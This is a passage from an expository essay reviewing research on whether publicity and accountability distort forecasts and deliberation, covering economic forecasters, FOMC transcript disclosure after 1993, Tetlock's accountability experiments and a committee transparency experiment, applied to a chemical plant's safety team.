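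This is not enough to show that they were shading their numbers, because averages usually beat individuals even when everyone is honest, as some people's errors cancel out others'. It is more telling that the size of the deviations varied with the forecaster's industry, as a model of publicity-seeking predicted. In that model, employers pay forecasters for accuracy and for the publicity that comes from being right when others are wrong. Forecasters whose pay depends more on publicity should stray further from the consensus, even if they all have the same information.

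For example, a small firm that sells forecasts could attract clients for years because it was the only one to predict a recession. A manufacturer that uses its economist's demand forecasts to plan production gains little from the same publicity. The safety team at the chemical plant is more like the manufacturer's economist, so on this theory, publishing the team's estimate would do little to make it bolder unless the company began to benefit from the attention.

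The results fit the publicity model, but the economists were not randomly assigned to their employers, so other differences between industries could also explain the results. Some industries may have better-informed forecasters or attract people who enjoy disagreeing.

Age also seems to matter among forecasters whom readers can identify. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that economists made more radical forecasts as they became older and more established. Their accuracy also got significantly worse, because radical forecasts tend to be less accurate. Lamont took this as a sign that forecasters were managing their reputations. An unusual forecast that turns out wrong may make a beginner look incompetent, but an established economist's reputation can survive it. However, older economists might also be more stubborn or more attached to a favourite theory,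 which would affect their private forecasts too.

One way to separate these explanations is to look for the same pattern in anonymous forecasts. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Stark (1997) repeated Lamont's test, which had used a *Business Week* survey, with the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey and got contradictory results. Stark argues that a difference in method between the two surveys could reconcile the results within a more general theory of forecasting. Anonymity is the obvious candidate. If experienced economists are bold only because readers know who made each forecast, their boldness should disappear when their forecasts are anonymous.

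The two surveys may simply attract different people. The unreliable identification numbers in the Philadelphia Fed's early data would also make experience harder to measure, which could hide a real effect.

### Public forecasts in an anonymous survey

Comparisons like Stark's assume that people answer anonymous surveys more honestly, which may not be true. Marinovic and colleagues reported an industry view that forecasters often give anonymous surveys the numbers they have already prepared for public release. Producing a second set takes work and earns them nothing. Some may also worry that the survey's organisers, who know their identities, would notice the difference.

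Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found signs of strategic behaviour in professional forecasts by examining how forecasters respond to news. Suppose an economist has private evidence that inflation will be high and raises a forecast from 2% to 3%. If inflation averages only 2.7% after many such revisions, the economist is moving the forecast too far in response to private evidence. If the economist weighed the evidence correctly and reported honestly, the size of a revision would not help anyone predict the error that followed.

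Gemmi and Valchev found that forecasters overreacted to private information and underreacted to public information. This fits the contest theory, since private information is what makes a forecast differ from rival forecasts.

Forecasters cannot stand out to readers who don't know which forecast is theirs, so this explanation applies to an anonymous survey only if respondents wrote their forecasts for another audience, such as their clients.

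For comparison, Gemmi and Valchev looked at forecasters with no such incentive, the Federal Reserve staff who prepare the Greenbook forecasts for the FOMC. These forecasts showed neither overreaction nor underreaction, according to the slides for *Biased surveys*.

The slides also estimate that the surveyed forecasters' honest beliefs were 30–100% less dispersed than the forecasts they submitted. The beliefs were also an estimated 20–30% more rigid, meaning that forecasters changed their minds more slowly than they revised their published forecasts.

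Estimates of how much forecasters exaggerate their disagreement vary widely. At the lower end, they exaggerate real differences of opinion. At the upper end, the economists surveyed all hold the same opinion and publish different forecasts only to stand out, which is hard to believe. The estimates come from a model that assumes forecasters want to stand out, so they depend on that assumption being right. Even so, the spread of published forecasts may overstate how much experts disagree or how uncertain the future is.

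Overconfidence could produce much the same pattern. Adam, Kuang and Xie, in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, split each forecast revision into a part that public information could explain and a part that it couldn't. They too found that forecasters overreacted to the unexplained part, at almost every horizon and for almost every variable. They attribute this to forecasters sincerely overrating their private information. Broer and Kohlhas also found that individual forecasters revise too much, which fits either explanation.

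Whether the cause is overconfidence or strategy matters for disclosure because overconfident forecasters would make the same mistake in a private memo. The Greenbook comparison somewhat supports the strategic explanation, but the Fed's staff differ from the surveyed economists in more than their audience. They work as a large team, and colleagues may talk one another out of relying too heavily on a hunch.

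Gemmi and Valchev's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that anonymity explains Stark's results. If forecasters copy their public numbers into the Philadelphia Fed's survey, experienced economists should look as bold there as they do in *Business Week*. But if anonymity changes their answers, the survey should contain less exaggeration than it does. Both explanations could be partly right if only some respondents copy. A researcher could check by comparing each respondent's survey answers with their published forecasts, but would need the organisers' confidential list of names.

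### Seeing other people's forecasts

Publishing a forecast gives the forecaster an audience and lets other forecasters see the number before they settle on their own. They may copy it because they fear embarrassment or because they sensibly learn from it. Anonymity reduces only the copying caused by fear, while hiding the earlier figure until later forecasters have finished prevents both kinds.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied forecasts on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs predict company earnings. They used the site's records to see how much public information each user had viewed before making a forecast. Users who viewed more put less weight on their own knowledge. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average of all users' forecasts became less accurate.

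Both can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose ten engineers estimate the same quantity, each using private evidence with an independent error of variance 1. A consultant's published estimate also has an error variance of 1. If the engineers have not seen it and report their own evidence, each has an expected squared error of 1, while the average of their ten reports has an expected squared error of 0.1.

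If the engineers see the consultant's estimate, each can improve by reporting the midpoint between it and their own evidence. Each engineer's expected squared error falls to 0.5, but that of the average rises to 0.275 because all ten reports now contain half of the consultant's mistake, which averaging cannot remove. A manager would do better to collect the ten estimates first and then combine them with the consultant's, which would reduce the expected squared error to about 0.09.

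Users who look at more information may differ from those who look at less, so Da and Huang also ran experiments with Estimize. The site hid other people's forecasts for randomly chosen stocks and users. The average forecast was more accurate when people forecast independently, and Estimize was convinced enough to switch to a "blind" system in November 2015. The experiments changed what forecasters could see, so they are evidence about copying and learning, not about whether people become more candid without an audience.

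People who see a consensus do not always move towards it. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* examines Israeli companies' inflation forecasts using a survey that controlled what the companies were told about the consensus. Researchers usually have to guess whether a forecaster had seen it. The study found a significant tendency towards anti-herding, or moving away from the consensus, and this tendency varied with the level of inflation.

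Economists competing for publicity have an obvious reason to anti-herd, but it is less clear why a company answering a survey would want to stand out. Perhaps managers trusted the prices they were paying and charging more than they trusted an average of other people's opinions. If so, the result is closer to the overconfidence that Adam and colleagues describe than to competition for publicity.

A German experiment may help to separate these motives. According to its description on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a randomly chosen group of financial experts learn what share of forecasters had previously given a lower growth forecast than they did. The researchers can then see whether these experts revise their forecasts towards those of the others or away from them. Any change would need careful interpretation, because an honest forecaster who learns that most other experts expect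 slower growth also has reason to reconsider.

### From stock analysts to salaried risk staff

A chemical company's safety team has different commercial incentives from stock analysts. Hong and Kubik found that job moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism for analysts who covered companies whose shares their own brokerage had underwritten. Brokerages apparently rewarded analysts who promoted stocks. A safety engineer has no shares to promote and no outside client to win, so the engineer's estimate may never have contained some of the optimism that anonymity removed from analysts' forecasts.

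But the engineer may face a different pressure that anonymity does not relieve. An analyst usually assesses companies other than their own employer, and hiding the analyst's name makes it harder for an offended company to know whom to blame. The safety team assesses its own employer, so the people it might offend are managers who know who wrote even an unsigned memo and who also decide promotions.

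The studies of analysts also compare named and anonymous forecasts that were all published, so they are better evidence on whether a published memo should name its writers than on whether to publish it. A company could still reward optimism in a confidential memo, and it could publish a memo while protecting the people who wrote it.

The Federal Reserve's staff are a closer match. They draw a salary, have no forecasts to sell and write mainly for the people who will make the decision. Their lack of overreaction suggests that salaried forecasters writing for insiders need not exaggerate their private information. However, a test of how forecasters respond to news can miss a constant bias, such as the understatement of risk that a company wanting to look safe would have most reason to encourage. A safety team that responded correctly to every new inspection would pass such a test even if it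 always reported a risk two percentage points lower than it believed.

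## Central banks before and after their deliberations were published

The Federal Reserve also has transcripts of FOMC meetings, a rare record of policymakers' conversations. Because the transcripts came to light in 1993, researchers can compare what the same people said before and after they knew the public would read their exact words.

### How the transcripts came to light

The FOMC has seats for seven governors, who work in Washington, and for the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. All of them join the debate, but only twelve vote at any one time. Hansen and colleagues report that staff taped the meetings and recorded over the tapes after the minutes were released, but filed typed transcripts without the members' knowledge.

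In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Banking Committee, proposed a bill that would make the Fed release full transcripts. He was angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks of sensitive information to the markets. President Clinton wrote to him in September that the bill could undermine market confidence in the Fed, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*.

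FOMC members held conference calls on 5 and 15 October to coordinate their testimony to Gonzalez's committee. Most learned about the typed transcripts on the second call. Four days later, 16 Fed officials testified and two more sent written statements. The committee had asked what records they knew of, but none mentioned the transcripts, according to The Texas Observer (1994). Gonzalez later announced that he had detailed notes of the 15 October call, in which members had discussed ways to block the transcripts' release, according to American Banker's *Gonzalez says he has notes on FOMC discussions*.

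The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year lag. A subcommittee recommended the same lag for new transcripts in July 1994, and the FOMC formally adopted it in February 1995. But Hansen and colleagues date the change from November 1993, because members by then already assumed that their words would eventually become public.

Besides the risk of bland debate, Greenspan worried that revealing possible future moves would affect markets and reduce the committee's flexibility (quoted in Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*). A five-year lag in publication mostly removes that second problem.

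The episode is a good natural experiment because the news surprised nearly everyone on the committee, and because the pressure for change came from Congress rather than from members' unhappiness with their own debates. When Hansen and colleagues excluded four members who had learned of the transcripts before October 1993, most of the estimated effects became larger.

The older transcripts record what members said in front of colleagues when they thought the public would not read it. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a "young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" was more moderate in opposing the governors. His remark appeared in a 1987 book, so some members were already holding back when they thought only the people in the room would know what they had said.

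### Counting words and topics

Each FOMC meeting under Greenspan had two main discussions. In the first, members described the state of the economy, largely from material they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. Hansen and colleagues expected the discipline effect to be stronger in the economic discussion, where preparation matters most, and the conformity effect to be stronger in the policy discussion, where members could agree with Greenspan's position.

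Hansen and colleagues first counted words, statements, questions and numbers. To study what members talked about, they used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words by how often they occur together. One group might contain "oil", "energy" and "barrel". The model then describes each member's remarks as a mixture of topics, such as 30% inflation and 10% trade. The researchers set the number of topics at 40 but did not have to decide in advance which words belonged to each.

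Hansen and colleagues also wanted to know which topics were associated with disagreement. The economist Ellen Meade had already read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower interest rate. They found the topics that best predicted Meade's 1,205 judgements. They could then use only the mix of topics in a member's remarks to estimate the chance that the member was not dissenting. This estimate picks up subtle shifts that a yes-or-no judgement would miss, but it could also change because a member talked about different topics while holding the same view.

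### Newcomers and veterans

The main analysis follows the 19 members serving in October 1993, over the four years before the change and the four years after it. The middle column of the table shows the average change in their behaviour. Newcomers have more to gain from impressing observers, so the right-hand column shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system.

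| Discussion and measure | Average change after 1993 | Newcomers' change relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Economy: numbers used | +53% | +48% |
| Economy: time on data topics | No clear change | +24% |
| Policy: total words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Policy: statements made | −16% | −34% |
| Policy: questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Policy: numbers used | +45% | +78% |
| Policy: estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

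Newcomers seem to have prepared more. The average member had previously used about eight numbers per meeting in the economic discussion, and newcomers' use rose by about four more than veterans' did. Newcomers also covered subjects that their colleagues did not, which is hard to do without extra reading.

In the policy discussion, newer members spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower set of topics. Their total word count did not fall relative to veterans', so they were apparently making a few long statements instead of joining in the argument. The estimated chance that they dissented fell by only about three percentage points relative to veterans. The loss of questions may matter more than this small drop in dissent. If a colleague thinks rates are too low and nobody asks why, the committee may never hear the evidence behind that opinion.

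As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when they should have found no effect. Almost none of the differences were statistically significant. However, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose about as much around the false date as around the real one, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The 48% figure is therefore weaker evidence of discipline than it looks. The rise in the time newcomers spent on data topics is more convincing, because that time fell around the false date.

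### Did the committee learn more?

If publication made newcomers work harder but speak less freely, their colleagues could have learned either more or less from them. To find out which, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, reasoning that when a member says something informative, others take up the subject. They compared the topics each member raised in the economic discussion with those colleagues covered in the policy discussion later that day. They also compared each member's topics in one meeting's policy discussion with colleagues' topics in the next meeting's. Their influence score gives extra credit for influencing members who are themselves influential.

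After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on the whole committee from one meeting to the next rose by about 1% to 6%, depending on how the researchers measured the similarity between topics. Their influence on Greenspan rose by about 2% to 12%, which matters because the committee rarely adopted a policy he opposed. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect outweighed the conformity effect. They say publication brought more information to the meetings even though it made the debate more sterile.

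The influence score is rather indirect evidence for this. It measures members relative to one another, so newcomers' scores would also have risen if their remarks had stayed the same and veterans' had become less useful. A newcomer could also score well by guessing what Greenspan would want to discuss next and preparing for it, without changing his mind. And the score does not show whether the committee set better interest rates.

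Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate the quality of members' advice by fitting a model to 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Members in the model have private evidence about the economy, personally lean towards higher or lower rates, and want to look expert. According to the model, publication made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, improving their advice in recessions but worsening it in booms.

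In the model, members do better because they suppress their biases to look competent and impartial. This explanation is quite different from the one Hansen and colleagues give, because the model leaves out any extra effort. Someone who habitually argues for high rates, for example, may become more willing to support a cut when the evidence favours one. If so, some of the disagreement that disappeared after 1993 was not worth keeping. But the researchers calculate the chance of a right recommendation from the model, so the result depends on its assumptions, including that every recommendation is for either tighter or looser policy and that the true experts always know which is correct.

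Their data also suggest that regional presidents began to pay more attention to audiences at home. Before publication, a president's disagreement with the chair had no clear relationship with unemployment in that president's region. Afterwards, presidents from regions with high unemployment argued for lower rates. The predicted chance of disagreeing with the chair fell from 29% to zero as regional unemployment rose from about three percentage points below the national rate to about three above. Presidents may have been sharing useful local information, or they may have been saying what they wanted people in their regions to read five years later. In the model, larger regional differences led to more policy mistakes when deliberations were public, but not when they were private.

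### Spoken and formal dissent

Meade and Stasavage (2008), the first researchers to use the 1993 episode, reached a gloomier conclusion. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, they used Meade's reading of the transcripts and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan once they knew the public would see what they said. In a VoxEU article, they also describe fewer interruptions and "off the cuff" remarks, and more prepared statements.

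This finding depends on comparing the years before 1993 with the years after. Hansen and colleagues' topic-based estimate shows no clear average change in dissent. When they used Meade's original judgements to compare newcomers with veterans, newcomers dissented less often relative to veterans, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Comparing governors with regional presidents gives stronger support for the view that publication reduced disagreement. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that spoken disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, who had previously disagreed with the chair 29% of the time, and by about 4 points among presidents. Both groups discussed the same economy at the same meetings, so a calmer economy would not easily explain why disagreement fell more among governors.

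This also helps explain why the newcomer comparison shows so little. If governors all became more agreeable together, whatever their experience, comparing newcomers with veterans would miss most of the change.

Federal Reserve governors rarely dissented in formal votes after 1993. *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) cites counts by Thornton and Wheelock showing that reserve bank presidents dissented 241 times and governors 208 times between 1957 and 2013. Presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents from 1994 to 2013. Governors' dissents therefore fell from about 5.5 a year before 1994 to one every five years, while presidents' fell from about 4.6 a year to 3.6.

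Calomiris and Mamaysky believe that governors now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. But formal votes were already public before 1993, so releasing transcripts did not newly expose anyone who voted no. Publication may have encouraged a general habit of unity, or governors may have stopped dissenting for other reasons. In April 2026, with the five-year lag still in force, one governor and three presidents dissented at one meeting, according to the statement reproduced by TrendMacro (2026). The prospect of publication evidently does not stop members who feel strongly enough from voting no.

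Some evidence suggests that governors' remarks became less informative as well as more agreeable. Calomiris and Mamaysky cite Cannon's finding that, before 1993, a more positive tone from either governors or presidents went with a stronger economy. Afterwards this remained true of presidents, but governors tended to sound more positive when the economy was weaker.

Cannon's result seems to contradict the conclusion that publication brought more information into meetings. The two may be compatible, because *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* found stronger results when it left out every governor except Greenspan. Perhaps less experienced presidents prepared and contributed more, while governors as a group said less of what they thought.

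### What else changed in the 1990s

Greenspan chaired the committee throughout the main comparison period, so a change of chairman cannot explain the results. He may have become more dominant over those years, especially over the governors, who worked in the same building. That could explain some of the fall in governors' dissent, but not the changes among newcomers, which remain when the governors are excluded from the analysis.

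The main analysis includes only people who were already on the committee in October 1993, so new members do not explain the result either. This matters because President Clinton appointed several academic economists, who might have made the discussion more technical.

Economic conditions are a bigger problem for simple before-and-after comparisons. Members may find it easier to agree when inflation is low and growth is steady, and Hansen and colleagues found that the topics rose and fell with the business cycle, with no obvious break in 1993. Comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings largely deals with this problem, but it doesn't rule out another change that affected newcomers more. For example, in 1993 the economist John Taylor published a simple formula for setting interest rates, and newer members may have been quicker to adopt that more numerical way of arguing.

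The Fed was also becoming more open in other ways. According to the economics blog Money and Banking, the FOMC began publishing minutes of its meetings in 1993 and started announcing rate changes on the day it made them in early 1994. Members could have changed their behaviour because they expected more public attention in general, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the transcripts. For a company considering whether to publish its risk assessments, however, a broad move towards openness may be the more relevant comparison.

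Some of the change may come from editing of the transcripts. From the 1994 meetings onwards, staff lightly edited speakers' words to make them easier to follow, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*. If they deleted brief interjections, the number of statements would have fallen even if nobody had spoken differently, which could inflate the 16% average fall. It would affect the comparison between newcomers and veterans only if newcomers made more of the remarks that editors cut.

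Finally, members may have started to argue in unrecorded conversations instead, as theories of committees that want to look united predict. The FOMC follows the spirit of a 1976 open-government law that keeps the whole committee from meeting unofficially beforehand, but members can still talk in pairs. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which decision he was leaning towards. Meyer arrived after the rule changed, so we can't tell from his account whether the visits began because of it. But because of such private talks, recorded disagreement could have fallen more than actual disagreement.

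Donald Kohn, who was on the Fed's staff in 1993 and later became its vice chair, says in Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026) that publication impeded discussion "to some extent", but that members prepared more because they relied more on written statements. He adds that recent chairs' practice of consulting members before meetings also reduces spontaneity. His account matches the statistical evidence fairly well, though one insider's recollections are no better than the data for separating the causes.

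### Members' own forecasts

FOMC members also submit their own forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment. For many years, the public initially saw only the ranges of these forecasts. Once the individual forecasts became available, economists could test whether members had deliberately skewed them.

*Strategic forecasting on the FOMC* (Tillmann, 2011) found that voting and non-voting members forecast inflation differently. Non-voters who favoured higher interest rates tended to forecast more inflation than the consensus, and non-voters who favoured lower rates tended to forecast less. For example, a non-voter who expected 2.5% inflation and wanted a rate rise might submit 2.8%. Tillmann interprets this as non-voters using their forecasts to influence voters.

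People who sincerely expect high inflation also have good reason to want high interest rates, so the link between forecasts and preferences proves little on its own. Comparing non-voters with voters is more informative, because voting rights rotate by the calendar, which should not affect an honest inflation forecast. The New York president always votes, the Chicago and Cleveland presidents take turns, and each of the other nine votes one year in three.

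Nakazono (2013) found in *Strategic behavior of Federal Open Market Committee board members* that governors kept their forecasts close to the committee's previous consensus, while regional presidents moved away from it. This looks like herding by the governors, who have permanent votes, and anti-herding by the presidents, most of whom vote in rotation. These results are weaker evidence of strategy than Tillmann's, because presidents collect information from businesses in their own regions and might sincerely disagree more.

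Both studies compare members with one another, and neither compares private forecasts with public ones. If Tillmann is right, the audience that mattered was the rest of the committee, so the forecasts in the archive would be an imperfect record of what members believed even if the Fed had never released them. Similarly, an engineer at the chemical company who has no say in whether the plant keeps running might raise the risk estimate from 10% to 15% to get the managers' attention.

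The staff's forecasts may also be less frank than they seem. Gemmi and Valchev found that these forecasts responded to news about as much as they should, but Calomiris and Mamaysky cite a study by Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah showing that the text Fed economists wrote alongside their numbers contained information that would have made the numbers more accurate. Fed researchers told Calomiris and Mamaysky that the Fed avoids sudden changes in its forecasts because they would look like admissions that it had missed something.

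A more innocent explanation is that a forecaster might give the most likely growth rate as a single number and use the text to warn of a possible but unlikely recession. Either way, someone who read only the number would know less than the forecaster did.

### What the Fed releases, and when

The Fed publishes its policy decision straight after each meeting and the minutes about three weeks later. It releases transcripts a whole year at a time, after a five-year lag, so the delay is almost a year longer for members' remarks from January than for those from December. Staff forecasts, which the Fed now calls Tealbooks, also come out after about five years.

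Once a quarter, the Federal Reserve publishes a summary of its members' projections straight after the meeting. The summary includes a chart on which each dot shows where one unnamed member thinks interest rates should go. The Fed publishes the full set of individual projections years later. By 2026, it had posted those for 2020, along with that year's transcripts.

The rules for transcripts remained in place through 2025, but they may not last much longer. Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May 2026, had argued in a 2023 interview that members "instinctively tend to hedge their bets" when a tape is running. According to Reuters, Warsh wanted to record only the final round of discussion, in which members explain their votes. The Bank of England adopted a similar arrangement after a review Warsh conducted in 2014.

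Warsh did not submit an interest-rate projection at the June 2026 meeting, according to *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026). He regards the published projections as guidance that constrains the committee. He seems to have left his forecast unwritten because it would be published at once, though he may also simply doubt that such forecasts are useful.

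The Fed has also set up a communications task force to consider changes to the quarterly projections and press conferences, according to Fortune (2026). The asset manager State Street says the wider review covers minutes and transcripts, and that the chair, acting alone, cannot abolish the main disclosures. American Banker's *Talk less, smile more* reported that the task force would suggest reforms at the end of 2026. In November the Fed was still releasing minutes on the usual schedule, publishing those of its October meeting three weeks after the meeting ended.

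If the committee turns off the recorder for the first round, it will create a second natural experiment that is much harder to study than the first, because researchers will have no transcript of the debate the reform was meant to improve. They could still measure how members' recorded explanations of their votes changed.

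## Controlled experiments on observed and accountable judgement

Other things were changing when the Fed began publishing transcripts, and researchers have had trouble separating their effects from those of publication. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which participants will expect to have to justify their judgements. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. Its effects depend heavily on who is asking for the justification and what they want to know.

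### Known audiences and unknown ones

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran many of the early experiments. In one, described in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They told some participants that their answers would be anonymous, and the others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of those who expected a conversation knew nothing about their partner, while others learned that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

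Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before giving an opinion, and the rest gave their opinions first. Trained coders scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric would score 1, while someone who found certain crimes disgusting enough to deserve the death penalty, but worried about executing an innocent person, would score 3.

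| Audience | Opinion (thoughts first) | Complexity (thoughts first) | Opinion (opinion first) | Complexity (opinion first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 | 4.50 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 4.67 | 1.47 |

*Opinions run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.*

Among people who wrote down their thoughts first, those who knew their partner's views shifted their own opinions towards them. Those who did not know their partner's views hardly changed their opinions, but their thoughts became more complex, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections. The improvement was modest, since their average complexity score of 2.05 was still well below the score for clearly recognising two sides of an issue.

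People who gave their opinions first did not move significantly towards their partner's views. Having to justify themselves made their thinking simpler, and Tetlock and his colleagues concluded that they were collecting reasons why they had been right. A safety team that publishes a risk estimate every year may be tempted to do the same from the second year onwards, because it will have last year's figure to defend.

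The written thoughts also help to show whether an audience changes what people believe or only what they say. The researchers had promised to keep these notes confidential and show the partner only the opinions. People expecting a liberal partner still wrote down fewer conservative thoughts, about 0.5 per issue compared with 0.8 among people with no audience. When the researchers adjusted for the written thoughts, the shift in opinions shrank but did not disappear. The researchers suggest that people were really trying to see the issue as their partner would.

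A safety team that reacted this way might come to believe the lower figure it expected readers to prefer, and would then put that figure in its private version too. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that people's views can revert once the audience has gone, but by then the managers might already have acted on the memo.

Political opinions have no correct answer, so this experiment cannot show whether an audience makes people more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier work by Tetlock and Kim in which accountability reduced overconfidence when people predicted other people's behaviour. Only telling participants that the task was important increased their overconfidence. In *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, Ruscio asked 112 people to make clinical predictions and found that accountability sometimes improved their judgement of how confident to be, but not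 the accuracy of their predictions. An accountable safety team might similarly give a more realistic range around its 10% without getting closer to the true risk.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research showing when accountability reduces people's biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. Tetlock told Beck that only specialised forms of accountability help. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, for example, decision makers put the most resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

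*Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

The audiences for a published risk assessment may want different things. A plant's managers might want a low figure, while its neighbours might want a frank warning. Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied how people respond when they have to answer to conflicting audiences. Some look for a complex compromise, but others pass the decision to someone else, put it off or try to leave the situation. A safety team could do any of these without writing a false number, for instance by commissioning another review instead of giving an estimate.

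### Judging the reasoning or the result

A forecaster may have to answer for the reasoning behind a forecast or only for whether it came true. Many psychologists have preferred to judge the reasoning, arguing that people under pressure to deliver results think less carefully and cling to failing plans. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) reviewed the experiments behind this preference and found some limitations, including that most lasted only one session, which gave participants little chance to learn from their mistakes.

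A team that included Tetlock ran a much longer test in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean long-range missile test. The organisers randomly assigned forecasters to be judged on accuracy, on the quality of their forecasting process, or equally on both. The process score rewarded written explanations that other forecasters found useful and habits associated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often.

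The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages by squared error. On their scale, a perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The group judged on accuracy did best, with 0.28, while the group judged on process scored 0.33 and the group judged on both scored 0.30. When forecasters were scored individually, the gap between the accuracy and process groups was much smaller, at about 0.02 points, and appeared mainly on questions that opened later in the season.

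The researchers think that people judged on accuracy felt freer to experiment and discover what worked. But they also received accuracy scores throughout the season. People judged on process could see how events turned out but received their accuracy scores only at the end, so some of the accuracy group's advantage may have come from better feedback.

Forecasters judged on process wrote more persuasive explanations than those judged on accuracy. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of viewings, compared with 8.2% for explanations by the accuracy group. Most of the changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group wrote the explanation. If a team publishes a safety memo to help readers form their own view, judging the team on its reasoning may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

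The tournament also included forecasters who were not accountable at all, and their average forecasts were much worse, scoring 0.41. Accountability may not explain the gap, because these forecasters had joined through a separate recruitment drive and received neither training nor feedback. The researchers doubt that the lack of training explains it, because accountable forecasters scored about the same with or without training. The lack of feedback remains a plausible explanation, so a safety team that received regular scores in private might improve without any outside audience.

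Serious accidents are too rare for the company to score its safety team's estimates of them, but it could also ask the team to forecast more frequent events, such as the number of near misses next quarter, and score those forecasts. That would give the team some of the feedback that tournament forecasters had, though someone good at predicting near misses may still be bad at estimating the chance of an explosion.

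### Committees with an observer

When colleagues have to pool what they know, each person's report is only part of an internal assessment. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) put 132 students in Zurich into small committees whose members wanted to look well informed, then varied how much an observer could see.

In each round, a computer chose a blue jar or a red jar with equal probability, and two committee members had to decide which it had chosen. Each member had a 25% chance of being well informed and seeing a ball that always matched the jar. Otherwise, the member saw a ball that matched 55% of the time. The members told each other which colour they had seen, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose red only if both members voted for it, so blue was the default.

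A third participant, the observer, then learned the true colour and estimated how likely each member was to have been well informed. Members earned more when the observer gave them a higher estimate, but nothing extra for getting the jar right. The experiment therefore isolates the wish to look competent, much as the reputation models do. The 2016 manuscript of the paper reports how often the committees made the wrong choice:

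| What the observer saw | Errors, blue jar | Errors, red jar | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, each vote and the discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The committees were right 73% of the time when their deliberations were secret and 67% of the time when everything was open. This overall difference is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points. The rise in errors on red jars, from 26% to 51%, is far too large to be due to chance.

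The chats help to explain what went wrong. When the chats were private, 92% of members told their partner how well informed they were, and almost nobody lied. When the observer could read them, only about half of members mentioned this. Most of those members said they were well informed, and about half of these statements were false.

Poorly informed members also became less willing to change their minds. When a partner had reported the opposite colour and claimed to be well informed, they always switched their vote in secret but less than half the time in the open. Switching made sense even though some of the claims were false, but it would have shown the observer that they had been unsure at first. This reluctance did more harm when the jar was red, because a single vote for blue was enough to block the right decision.

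Publishing the votes while keeping the discussion secret did not solve the problem, although Fehrler and Hughes had expected it to work as well as full secrecy. About 19% of well-informed members lied to their partner about the colour they had seen. Well-informed members had something to gain from withholding what they knew, because a correct vote is better evidence of being well informed when poorly informed members often vote incorrectly. Before 1993 the FOMC published votes but not transcripts, so its private discussions may have suffered from a similar problem.

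Openness may still suit an organisation that particularly wants to avoid abandoning its default by mistake. Observers earned three times as much for a correct decision on a blue jar as on a red one, and they did slightly better under full openness, though not by a statistically significant amount. In the case of a chemical plant, open deliberation could leave more dangerous plants running if a company shuts a plant only when two inspectors agree that it is dangerous, but could close more safe plants if the company keeps one running only when both agree that it is safe.

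This experiment could not produce a discipline effect, because the members, unlike those of the FOMC, had no evidence to check and no way to prepare. It shows how the wish to look competent can harm a discussion, but not whether better preparation would make up for the harm.

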